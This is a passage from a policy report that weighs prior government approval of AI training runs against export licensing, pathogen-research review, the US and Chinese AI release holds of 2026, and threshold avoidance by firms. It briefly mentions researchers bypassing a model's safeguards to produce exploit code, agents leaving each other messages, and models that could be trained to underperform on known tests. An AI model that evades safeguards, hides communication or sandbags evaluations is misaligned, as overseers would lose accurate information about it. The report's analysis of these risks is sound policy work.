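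Other evidence points to long delays, though most of it comes from critics or interested parties. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely, and says the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. Only 30% of the companies it surveyed thought the bureau largely followed its own procedures and timelines. Even for allies such as Canada and Japan, chip licences took an average of 76 days in early 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

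Several firms told CSIS that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to be stuck at the final stage while officials waited for instructions from the bureau's leaders. If so, the leaders were blocking exports without formally denying the applications. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires officials to tell applicants the status of their applications and the reason for any denial, but officials can avoid giving a reason by never denying the application. A duty to explain refusals therefore needs to come with a duty to explain delays, or officials will have an incentive to leave awkward cases undecided.

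### Research on enhanced pathogens

From 2017, a framework known as P3CO required agencies funding research within the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to refer some projects for an extra review. They had to refer a project if they reasonably expected it to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible or more deadly.

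HHS says its reviewers considered only four projects. They accepted two in 2018 after recommending changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the reviewers found the enhanced-pathogen work in both unacceptable as proposed. The 2019 project still received money for its other parts, but the 2024 project received none. The refusal rate was therefore 25% or 50%, depending on whether the 2019 project counts as a refusal. According to an older HHS page, however, reviewers had found some of the 2019 project's enhanced-pathogen work acceptable.

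This is by far the highest refusal rate of the three regimes, yet the review may have missed many projects. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by Congress's audit office, found that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so funding agencies could interpret it differently and the department couldn't be sure it was seeing every project it should. The framework also covered only research the department funded, and its reviewers' recommendations to the funding agency weren't binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

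GAO judged the framework against five requirements it also uses for nuclear safety and offshore oil: the ability to carry out reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and the power to enforce decisions. These requirements concern whether an authority can do its job, rather than what an applicant can expect from it, which the six clauses cover. An authority could meet every 60-day deadline without having anyone who understood the science. In a later review, GAO found that the department still didn't always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

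A compute threshold largely avoids the referral problem. Calder can dispute whether some of its synthetic data counts, but it can't plausibly call a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP small. P3CO's trigger was closer to the actual danger, which made it much easier to interpret as not applying. The officials who had to apply it also worked for an agency that wanted to fund the research.

In July 2026 the government replaced P3CO and a broader 2024 policy. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and relies less on lists of named pathogens. Institutions must now assess all their life-science research for the risk of certain outcomes, such as a pathogen becoming easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Projects that might fall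 under the ban can still get funding after a review that includes an independent outside body. An institution that breaks the rules may lose federal funding for up to five years.

The new policy should catch dangers that a list would miss, but it gives reviewers more to interpret. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter rules fear its vague wording could make matters less clear. GAO had criticised the old framework for leaving one phrase undefined, and the new policy leaves at least two open to interpretation, "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences".

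### Can a list cover unknown dangers?

Supporters of discretion argue that nobody can list AI's dangers in advance because the technology keeps surprising its developers, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. Smith considers speed perhaps the most important quality in an AI regulator, because the regulator must respond to unexpected breakthroughs.

Lists can also lag behind known dangers. The United States keeps a list of pathogens that laboratories may hold only under strict controls. Health officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged virus, such as the one that causes COVID-19, would burden the clinics and laboratories trying to diagnose and treat it. The law lets officials waive the controls in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days.

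A supporter of rules can answer that officials should update the list faster. If they learn that agents are leaving each other messages, they can require every developer to record all communication between agents. That is fairer than delaying Calder alone, and it covers rivals whose agents are doing the same thing unnoticed. But this works only if officials can describe the problem and know a remedy. If they have one alarming test result and no idea how to fix the problem, a new condition that no developer can meet would block everyone.

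Discretion is useful between the time someone notices a danger and the time officials can write a sensible rule about it. Before that, officials can't refuse a run for a reason nobody has thought of. This limited use supports a power to hold a run for, say, 30 days, provided that officials name the danger and show their evidence. Calder would then have to answer only that concern, rather than prove that its run was safe in every respect. A hold of this length would still cost it about $70 million in idle chips, so officials should raise such concerns while the application is under review if they can.

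### Who gains from discretion?

When approval is discretionary, it helps to know the officials who decide. Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections to officials just to find out the status of their applications. These were mostly large companies, and 94% of respondents had full-time compliance staff. A small company without such contacts would be even worse off. In AI, a 60-day hold on one developer could give a rival a two-month lead, so companies would have a strong incentive to seek officials' favor. De Mooy has similar concerns about the government's pressure on AI companies in 2026, when Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days under an export-control order.

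But complicated rules can also entrench large companies, as Smith warns. If an application costs $5 million to prepare, that adds about 2% to the cost of Calder's $210 million run but 7% to a smaller company's $70 million run. Large companies can also afford to help draft the conditions, and they employ many of the experts whom officials need to consult. The regulator may then come to see the industry's problems as the industry does, which economists call capture.

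Rules make capture easier to spot, though they don't prevent it. If a published condition suits only companies that own their data centres, every other company can read it and object. But a start-up may never find out that an official took three months longer over its application than over Calder's. Publishing each decision with its reasons and the time it took would make such unequal treatment easier to spot, because outsiders could compare how officials treated similar applicants.

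Uncertainty costs companies money even when they eventually get consent. If Calder has a one-in-five chance of a 60-day hold, the expected cost is about $28 million, the same as that of a guaranteed 12-day wait. Calder might accept that risk because it has other models to sell, but a start-up planning its only large run might not find investors. More than half of the firms in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of licensing delays, and several had stopped pursuing certain opportunities.

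Some of this uncertainty comes from the danger itself, since a developer trying a method that nobody understands shouldn't be sure of getting approval. But the danger doesn't justify uncertainty about when the decision will come. Officials can set a deadline for even the hardest case, and if the evidence is still too thin by then, they can refuse and explain what was missing.

A law could use routine approval for a training run's security and shutdown procedures and discretionary approval for starting reinforcement learning in the same run. The developer should bear the burden of proof for the discretionary approval, because by then it has the model and most of the evidence.

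An appeal against such a judgement would have to be fast. If a court took a year, the idle chips would cost Calder about $850 million, four times the price of the run, so the company would accept almost any decision rather than appeal. A specialist tribunal that could see confidential evidence and rule within three weeks would be much more useful. Its judges could check whether the officials had evidence for their fears and had treated other developers the same way, though they would be no better than the officials at predicting what a model will do.

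## What do existing government approvals of AI releases show?

Governments have held up the release of finished AI models in China since 2023 and in the United States since June 2026. These cases are the nearest AI evidence on prior approval, and they can show whether officials will use such a power, how they decide and whether companies obey. They are much weaker evidence about training, because developers had already trained the models and paid for the computation when officials stepped in. A company like Calder loses sales when a release is held up, but it can start training its next model on the same chips that day. Holds could still affect training if developers expected them and planned different models, but that effect would be visible only in models released later.

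### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House responded with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order allows the government up to 30 days with new models before a wider release. A draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given it 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cybersecurity abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on will count. If it will, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

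The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though some accounts say they count back from public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. If Calder handed over a model on 1 July, its partners might get it on 31 July and everyone else some weeks later.

Every step is optional on paper, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger.

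### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, the government used a different, compulsory power. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a program that sent Fable a message about once a minute. It stopped getting answers at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the letter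 arrived.

The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable before the letter was sent, and that Amodei had declined. If Sacks is right, officials turned to compulsion only after a request had failed.

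Anthropic disputes that there was much to fix. It tested older and weaker models and found all of them could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the shutdown removed a popular product without removing the ability that worried officials. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but the government hasn't published evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee only that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026).

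Kessler also explained that the government could act so fast because the bureau can skip the usual review by other departments if it sends an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter privately tells a single company that it needs a licence.

The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote on Mondaq that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of the bureau's advisory opinions had suggested that it was not one. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

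By citing an existing law, officials can hold back a model for weeks and lift the hold before a court decides whether it was lawful. The Commerce Department cited an export law for its controls and withdrew them after 18 days. Writing about the June order, Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that no statute supported. That may be true of a scheme that the government declares openly.

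Accounts of how the controls ended differ. The Commerce Department sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first (Mayer Brown incorrectly says one week). It let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos without a licence, but did not ease the controls on Fable. S&P Global describes the later outcome as a partial reversal. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing on 30 June that the controls "are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days. It continued to coordinate with the government over who else could use Mythos, so officials kept some influence after the legal requirement ended.

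Judged by the six clauses in the previous section, the June letter was almost entirely discretionary. It had no published criteria, no deadline and no detailed reasons, and the ban lasted until officials chose to lift it.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter. Instead, at the government's request, it launched what OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls a limited preview. About 20 organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

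It isn't clear how much control the government had over the list of participants. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which suggests that it chose the customers itself and kept officials informed. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described officials approving access customer by customer, which would have given them a veto over each one.

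Either way, the request had no published criteria or deadline, and OpenAI had no formal order to challenge in court. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It described the preview as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

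The order had given officials until 1 August to design the voluntary process. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the document with the companies they had invited.

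Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who had access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

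Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The order had mentioned models under development, which might have given the government an early view of training. In practice, the review seems to come at the end of development, when a developer is least able to change how the model is trained.

According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), officials showed the framework at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. By September, companies were working largely from memory and still didn't know how to start a review or who would examine their models. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

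The secrecy helps companies that were briefed. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out, and a coalition from left and right called on the White House to publish the document. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, since a developer could train a model to do badly on tests it had seen, but they don't explain why the rules on deadlines or confidentiality are secret.

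On the six clauses, the framework improves on the June letter in one respect, by setting a 30-day time limit. A developer that has heard nothing by then may formally release its model without approval.

The administration has since relied more on companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on models during training as well as deployment, with an internal team and an external auditor to check them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This is the closest the administration has come to overseeing training, but the companies apply the controls themselves and don't need official approval for a run. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting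 to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

Federal review of new models was still voluntary in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would make it compulsory, though a developer could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. The government's ability to carry out reviews is also uncertain. According to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, the Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its assessments and has a budget of $10 million a year. That is about a twentieth of what Calder would spend renting chips for one run.

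### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the US government now licenses AI releases in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration now sets the standards for the most advanced models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may use them. He considers the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer, and says OpenAI's compliance two weeks later showed that the threat worked.

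People with very different politics have concluded that government approval is mandatory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to the burden on companies, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the events of June as proof that the order had actually created an involuntary approval system.

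The administration answers that the process is voluntary, as the order states. But in July, when asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. A company that skips the voluntary review therefore risks an export ban.

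Conner's claim about OpenAI is harder to establish. The two-week gap between the events is consistent with both his explanation and OpenAI's, which is that a short preview was the quickest way to a full release while the government worked out its process. OpenAI may have acted out of both fear and a willingness to cooperate.

"Licensing" is also slightly the wrong word, because a licence normally gives its holder some protection. If Calder holds a valid permit, it knows that it has met the requirements and can plan around them. Anthropic had no such assurance. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch but still blocked the model three days after release. Companies have taken on much of the burden of a licensing system without the certainty it is supposed to provide.

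The system also reaches few developers, and is best described as an informal veto over the closed models of a few American companies. Companies with less advanced models are likely to fall outside the framework, which expressly doesn't restrict open models after release. The framework also relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers have no such motive.

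That is still a lot of power for an administration to hold without a statute. Conner fears that a president could delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's outputs, and that the public might never find out. He doesn't show that this has happened. He proposes giving the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

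### What the companies did and what they trained

Both companies obeyed quickly. The holds changed when the public got the models and, in one case, how the product worked.

| Model | Length of the hold | What the company did | Announced change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 19 days | Withdrew it worldwide | A new filter, which also blocks more harmless coding requests |
| Mythos 5 | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for others | Withdrew it, then restored it in stages | None |
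| GPT-5.6 | 12 days until clearance | Delayed the public launch and ran a preview | None |

The filter is the only clear example of a company training something because of government pressure. It is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests to Fable and its responses. Anthropic trained an improved version while the controls were in force and claims that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic doesn't mention retraining Fable itself. A developer that has to satisfy officials about a finished model will usually add a filter, because that is far cheaper and faster than retraining the model.

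There is little sign that the holds made either company less ambitious. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach its highest level of cybersecurity risk, so having to delay GPT-5.6 had evidently not persuaded it to avoid such abilities. But this is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have done most of Astra's training before June. A better test would compare the companies' training plans from before June with their later plans.

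A short hold may change so little because its expected cost is small compared with the cost of the training run. As a rough example, suppose Calder expects its new model to earn $2 billion in its first year, or about $5.5 million a day. A 19-day hold would cost it about $104 million if it never recovered the lost sales. With a one-in-five chance of such a hold, the expected cost is about $21 million, a tenth of what the run costs in chip rental. That would justify spending more on safeguards and on talking to officials, but not canceling the run. A permanent refusal would cost Calder the whole $2 billion, but the American government hasn't yet tried one.

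One delay may have affected training itself, but Anthropic chose it, and no official is reported to have ordered it. In late November the company announced that it was putting off work on its latest model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release, to give researchers time to develop new protections. InfoCom had described a six-week delay to pre-training. If these accounts concern the same decision, they disagree about whether it delayed training, which is the most important point here. Amodei said that he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

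The holds gave both companies a reason to seek clearer rules. Anthropic had argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After it got Fable back, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to every leading developer. It also promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. These commitments cost money, and a smaller company would struggle to match them.

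### Registration in China

China has a much more regular system, though it also controls release rather than training. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The measures don't apply to a model its developer never offers to the public in mainland China, so Calder could train a model there and use it internally without registering it.

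Registration works as prior approval in practice, although the official term, *bei'an* ("putting on record"), suggests a notification. A developer tests its own service, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Local officials check the documents and test the model before the case goes to the national office, which publishes a list of registered services. An app built on an already registered model can go through a simpler local procedure.

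To meet a technical standard from February 2024, developers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass by making its model refuse anything that sounded political.

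The standard also affects training. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a sample, and it shouldn't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Like Smith's release licence, the standard therefore lets the state influence what goes into a model without approving the training run.

The regulator reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. This is several times the 68 applications imagined earlier for a training authority, but checking answers against a standard takes far less judgement than deciding before training whether a model will be safe.

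The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, that staff had asked other companies for advice, and that the process took months. On the six clauses, China publishes detailed criteria and puts the burden on the developer, but at least one applicant got a slow decision and unclear reasons.

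The number of registrations, like a refusal rate, is a poor measure of how the system affects developers. The rules also took effect across China at once, during a worldwide boom in AI, so there is no similar group of Chinese companies without them for comparison. They clearly haven't stopped companies from training advanced models, since Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, both work under them. But the tests largely cover what a model will say, which a developer can usually fix with filters and post-training. Developers have little reason to train a smaller model, because it would have to pass the same tests.

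## Do firms change their plans to avoid needing approval?

Firms often change their plans to stay below a legal threshold, and evidence from mergers suggests that this can affect far more projects than officials block. Nobody has shown the same for AI training runs. Current compute rules require too little to make it worth shrinking a run to avoid them, and public estimates of compute are too rough to reveal modest changes.

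### When does a smaller run pay?

Suppose a developer can train a model just below the threshold without asking anyone, or apply for consent to train a larger one. V is the extra value of the larger run, p the chance of refusal, d the days of review, c the cost of each day's delay, and k the cost of applying. If officials refuse, the developer falls back on a run at the threshold. It should therefore apply if

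(1 − p) × V > c × d + k

The left side is what the developer can expect to gain by applying, and the right side is what it costs to ask.

If V is $400 million, p is 5%, c is $5 million and k is zero, the expected gain is $380 million. The developer then does better by staying below the threshold if the review takes longer than 76 days. These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with the chance of refusal.

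| Chance of refusal | Longest review worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 days |
| 5% | 76 days |
| 25% | 60 days |
| 50% | 40 days |
| 75% | 20 days |

The length of the review matters just as much. A 30-day review costs $150 million, and the developer would apply unless it thought the chance of refusal was above 62.5%. For a 60-day review, that threshold falls to 25%. Paperwork matters much less, since preparing a $5 million application shortens the longest worthwhile review by one day.

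Only the days a developer actually spends waiting count towards d, and it can avoid most of them by applying early. A 90-day review with a firm deadline can do less harm than a 40-day review that might overrun, because the developer knows how early to apply.

The value of the larger run also depends on how much larger it is. Suppose that tripling the compute from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP is worth $400 million, and that each equal percentage increase within that range is worth the same amount. With a 5% chance of refusal and a 30-day review, a developer planning a run between 10^26 and about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would do better to stop at 10^26. With a 60-day review, the upper end of that range rises to 2.4 × 10^26. Runs should then cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, and leave a gap just above it. The rule might also encourage larger runs beyond the gap, because a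 developer has to wait the same 60 days however much compute it requests.

In the model, p is the developer's own chance of being refused, not the authority's refusal rate. A developer that faces a 60-day review and puts that chance at 60% trains a smaller AI model, even if the authority approves almost every application it receives. Officials never hear of the original plan, so the refusal rate doesn't include it.

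### When mergers stopped needing a notice

American merger law is a good test of this model because Congress once changed the threshold abruptly. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, firms planning a merger above a certain size must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait, usually for up to 30 days. The agencies can then go to court to stop the merger. This requirement to notify and wait is weaker than prior approval.

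In 2001 the main threshold for notifying mergers rose from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared the mergers that no longer needed a notice with larger ones that still did. Within each group, he compared mergers between firms in the same industry with other mergers. A boom or a recession should affect both kinds of merger, but mainly firms merging with competitors have reason to fear the antitrust agencies.

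According to the online appendix to *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2018), notices for the newly exempt mergers fell from an average of 1,732 a year before the change to five a year after it, and investigations fell from about 160 to 12. There were about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than expected from the comparison groups. When Wollmann made the groups more alike by leaving out every merger above $150 million, mergers between competitors still rose by about a fifth relative to the others.

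Almost all of the increase came from mergers between competitors, even though every newly exempt firm avoided the fee, the paperwork and the wait. This suggests that fear of a challenge, the p in the model, had deterred firms much more than those burdens, which should have held back mergers of all kinds.

Before 2001 the agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year, of all sizes. That number leaves out most of the law's effect. The agencies would not have blocked all 324 mergers, though, since firms usually respond to a challenge by restructuring the deal rather than abandoning it.

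Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but doubts that they did any harm. The industry codes in Wollmann's data are far broader than real markets, so many of the "competitors" may never have competed. In 52 of 80 price-fixing cases from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the market affected. Stapp also notes that firms may have avoided the old threshold because they feared that a harmless merger would be challenged by mistake.

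Both points matter for whether the old threshold was better, but much less for whether firms respond to thresholds at all. If the codes misclassified mergers more or less at random, the two groups would look more alike than they really were, and the true response would be larger than Wollmann measured.

A threshold can also change what firms tell the public. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) looks at mergers with no published price, which his earlier study had to leave out. They made up almost 60% of more than 123,000 mergers, and after 2001 their number rose by nearly 50% relative to mergers with a published price. Law firms had been warning clients that an announcement could draw the agencies' attention to a merger they didn't have to report. Among the mergers with no published price too, those between competitors increased relative to others after the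 change.

The comparison between mergers and AI is limited because the law treats a merger between rivals as suspect, whereas a training run isn't suspect merely because it is large. An approval rule that works well should mainly deter developers with poor security or alarming results from their last model, and it probably would deter them much more than it would deter others.

### Deals priced just below the threshold

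Wollmann couldn't look for bunching at the $50 million threshold because people favor round prices anyway. He found 293 deals worth exactly $50,000,000, but only 31 in the four nearest price bands, each $100,000 wide. Since 2005, the threshold has changed every year with national income, so it usually falls on a figure that nobody would otherwise choose.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) used these yearly changes to study 19,886 American deals from 2001 to 2020, and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. The researchers sorted the deals into bands $2.5 million wide and calculated the expected number in each band by averaging the two neighbouring bands. The band just below the threshold held 176 deals, compared with an expected 121, and the band just above held 96, compared with an expected 141.

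They then looked for the same pattern where the law gave firms no reason to create it. It did not appear at the following year's threshold, or in industries that never have to notify. They also tried 50 false thresholds, and only one produced a sharper break than the real one.

The contracts suggest how firms kept deals below the threshold. Deals just below it more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the acquired business does. Earnouts give the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal. Sellers may also have accepted a lower price because their managers benefited in other ways. In 80% of the deals just below the threshold, the buyer had a continuing economic tie with the seller's chief executive, compared with 68% of those just above. Calder could similarly reduce its counted compute, for example by publishing its synthetic data before training so that the EU's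 count would exclude the compute used to generate it.

The law forbids firms from manipulating a deal's value to avoid giving notice. Wollmann found no bunching among mergers of kidney dialysis companies and thought the legal risk explained it. Results for the whole economy show that such a ban doesn't stop every firm, so a similar clause in a training law would need auditors to check compliance.

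Bunching may still be a small part of the response. The 55 extra deals just below the threshold come to about three a year, compared with Wollmann's 324 extra mergers between competitors a year. The two studies use different samples and measure different things, but the second figure is about a hundred times the first. Most firms that wanted to avoid scrutiny didn't need to adjust a deal's price by a few million dollars. They made deals well below the threshold or, while the old threshold applied, made no deals.

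A threshold can affect firms far from it, as a Finnish payroll tax did. Until 2009, firms whose assets lost more than €50,500 in value each year paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that level. While the tax was in force, there were about 18% fewer firms above the threshold than expected, and the shortfall extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold. Looking only at firms just below €50,500 would have missed most of the effect.

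Whether avoidance defeats a rule's purpose depends on how much the firm changes its plan. If two rivals cut the price of their merger by $2 million to avoid review, the merger harms customers just as much. Kepler and colleagues found that average profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more after deals between rivals just below the threshold than after similar deals just above it. Similarly, a developer that cuts a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP gets nearly the same model without a review. But a developer that cuts a run from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP will probably end up with a less capable model. This reduces the danger without a review if the original plan was dangerous, but if the plan was safe, the public loses a better model for no benefit.

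### The French firms with 49 employees

French employers take on many new duties when they reach 50 workers, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 workers, with a sharp drop at 50.

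They assumed that without these laws, the number of firms would fall with size along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. In the French data, the line breaks at 50 employees and continues at a lower level, so large firms are also rarer than expected. From the size of that drop, they estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

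*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler explanation for the bulge, which is that employers under-report their workers on tax returns. When the researchers recounted workers from payroll records, which list every employee and carry heavy fines for errors, the bulge at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two.

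A firm that under-reported its number of employees ran little risk, because the number doesn't affect its tax and tax inspectors have no reason to check it. But it is often the only figure that unions and employees can easily find. The share of firms that had a works council the next year, or had tried to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49. Many firms apparently avoided the duty by changing a number on a form while employing as many people as before.

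Garicano and colleagues report similar estimates of the cost from payroll data, because their method depends mainly on the lower line above 50 workers rather than the spike. This is a fair reply, but it relies on their assumption about what the line would look like without the laws. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, followed firms over time, compared those on either side of 50, and concluded that the threshold may have only limited effects on growth. The French case therefore provides strong evidence that firms misreport their size, but much weaker evidence that they stay small.

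A training authority could make the same mistake as the researchers who took the tax returns at face value. Suppose it receives a dozen declarations of about 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below its threshold. The developers may have shrunk their runs, or they may have chosen a way of counting that kept them under the threshold. If the authority allowed the European Commission's 30% margin for error, the true size of such a run could be almost 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials could find out which had happened by comparing the declarations with the cloud companies' bills, as the French researchers did with payroll records.

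France also makes crossing its threshold unusually expensive by attaching so many duties to it. A training law could spread its duties out, requiring a notice at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a security inspection at 10^26 and discretionary approval only at 3 × 10^26. Developers would have less reason to stop just below the first two thresholds, though officials would have three to enforce. Most of the avoidance would probably happen at the last threshold, because the approval requirement would still add a large burden.

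### Is there bunching in AI training?

Epoch AI's database has far too few models for a useful test of whether developers keep training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. According to Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 in April 2025 and two of those were above 10^26, which leaves about 28 in between. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than three would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. An excess of 45%, like the one just below the merger threshold, would mean about one extra model, which could easily be chance.

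A count like this varies by chance by roughly its square root. For an excess of 45% to stand out from that variation, researchers would need to expect about 20 models in that narrow band, and therefore about 200 between the two thresholds. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply only 84 models between the thresholds by the end of 2028.

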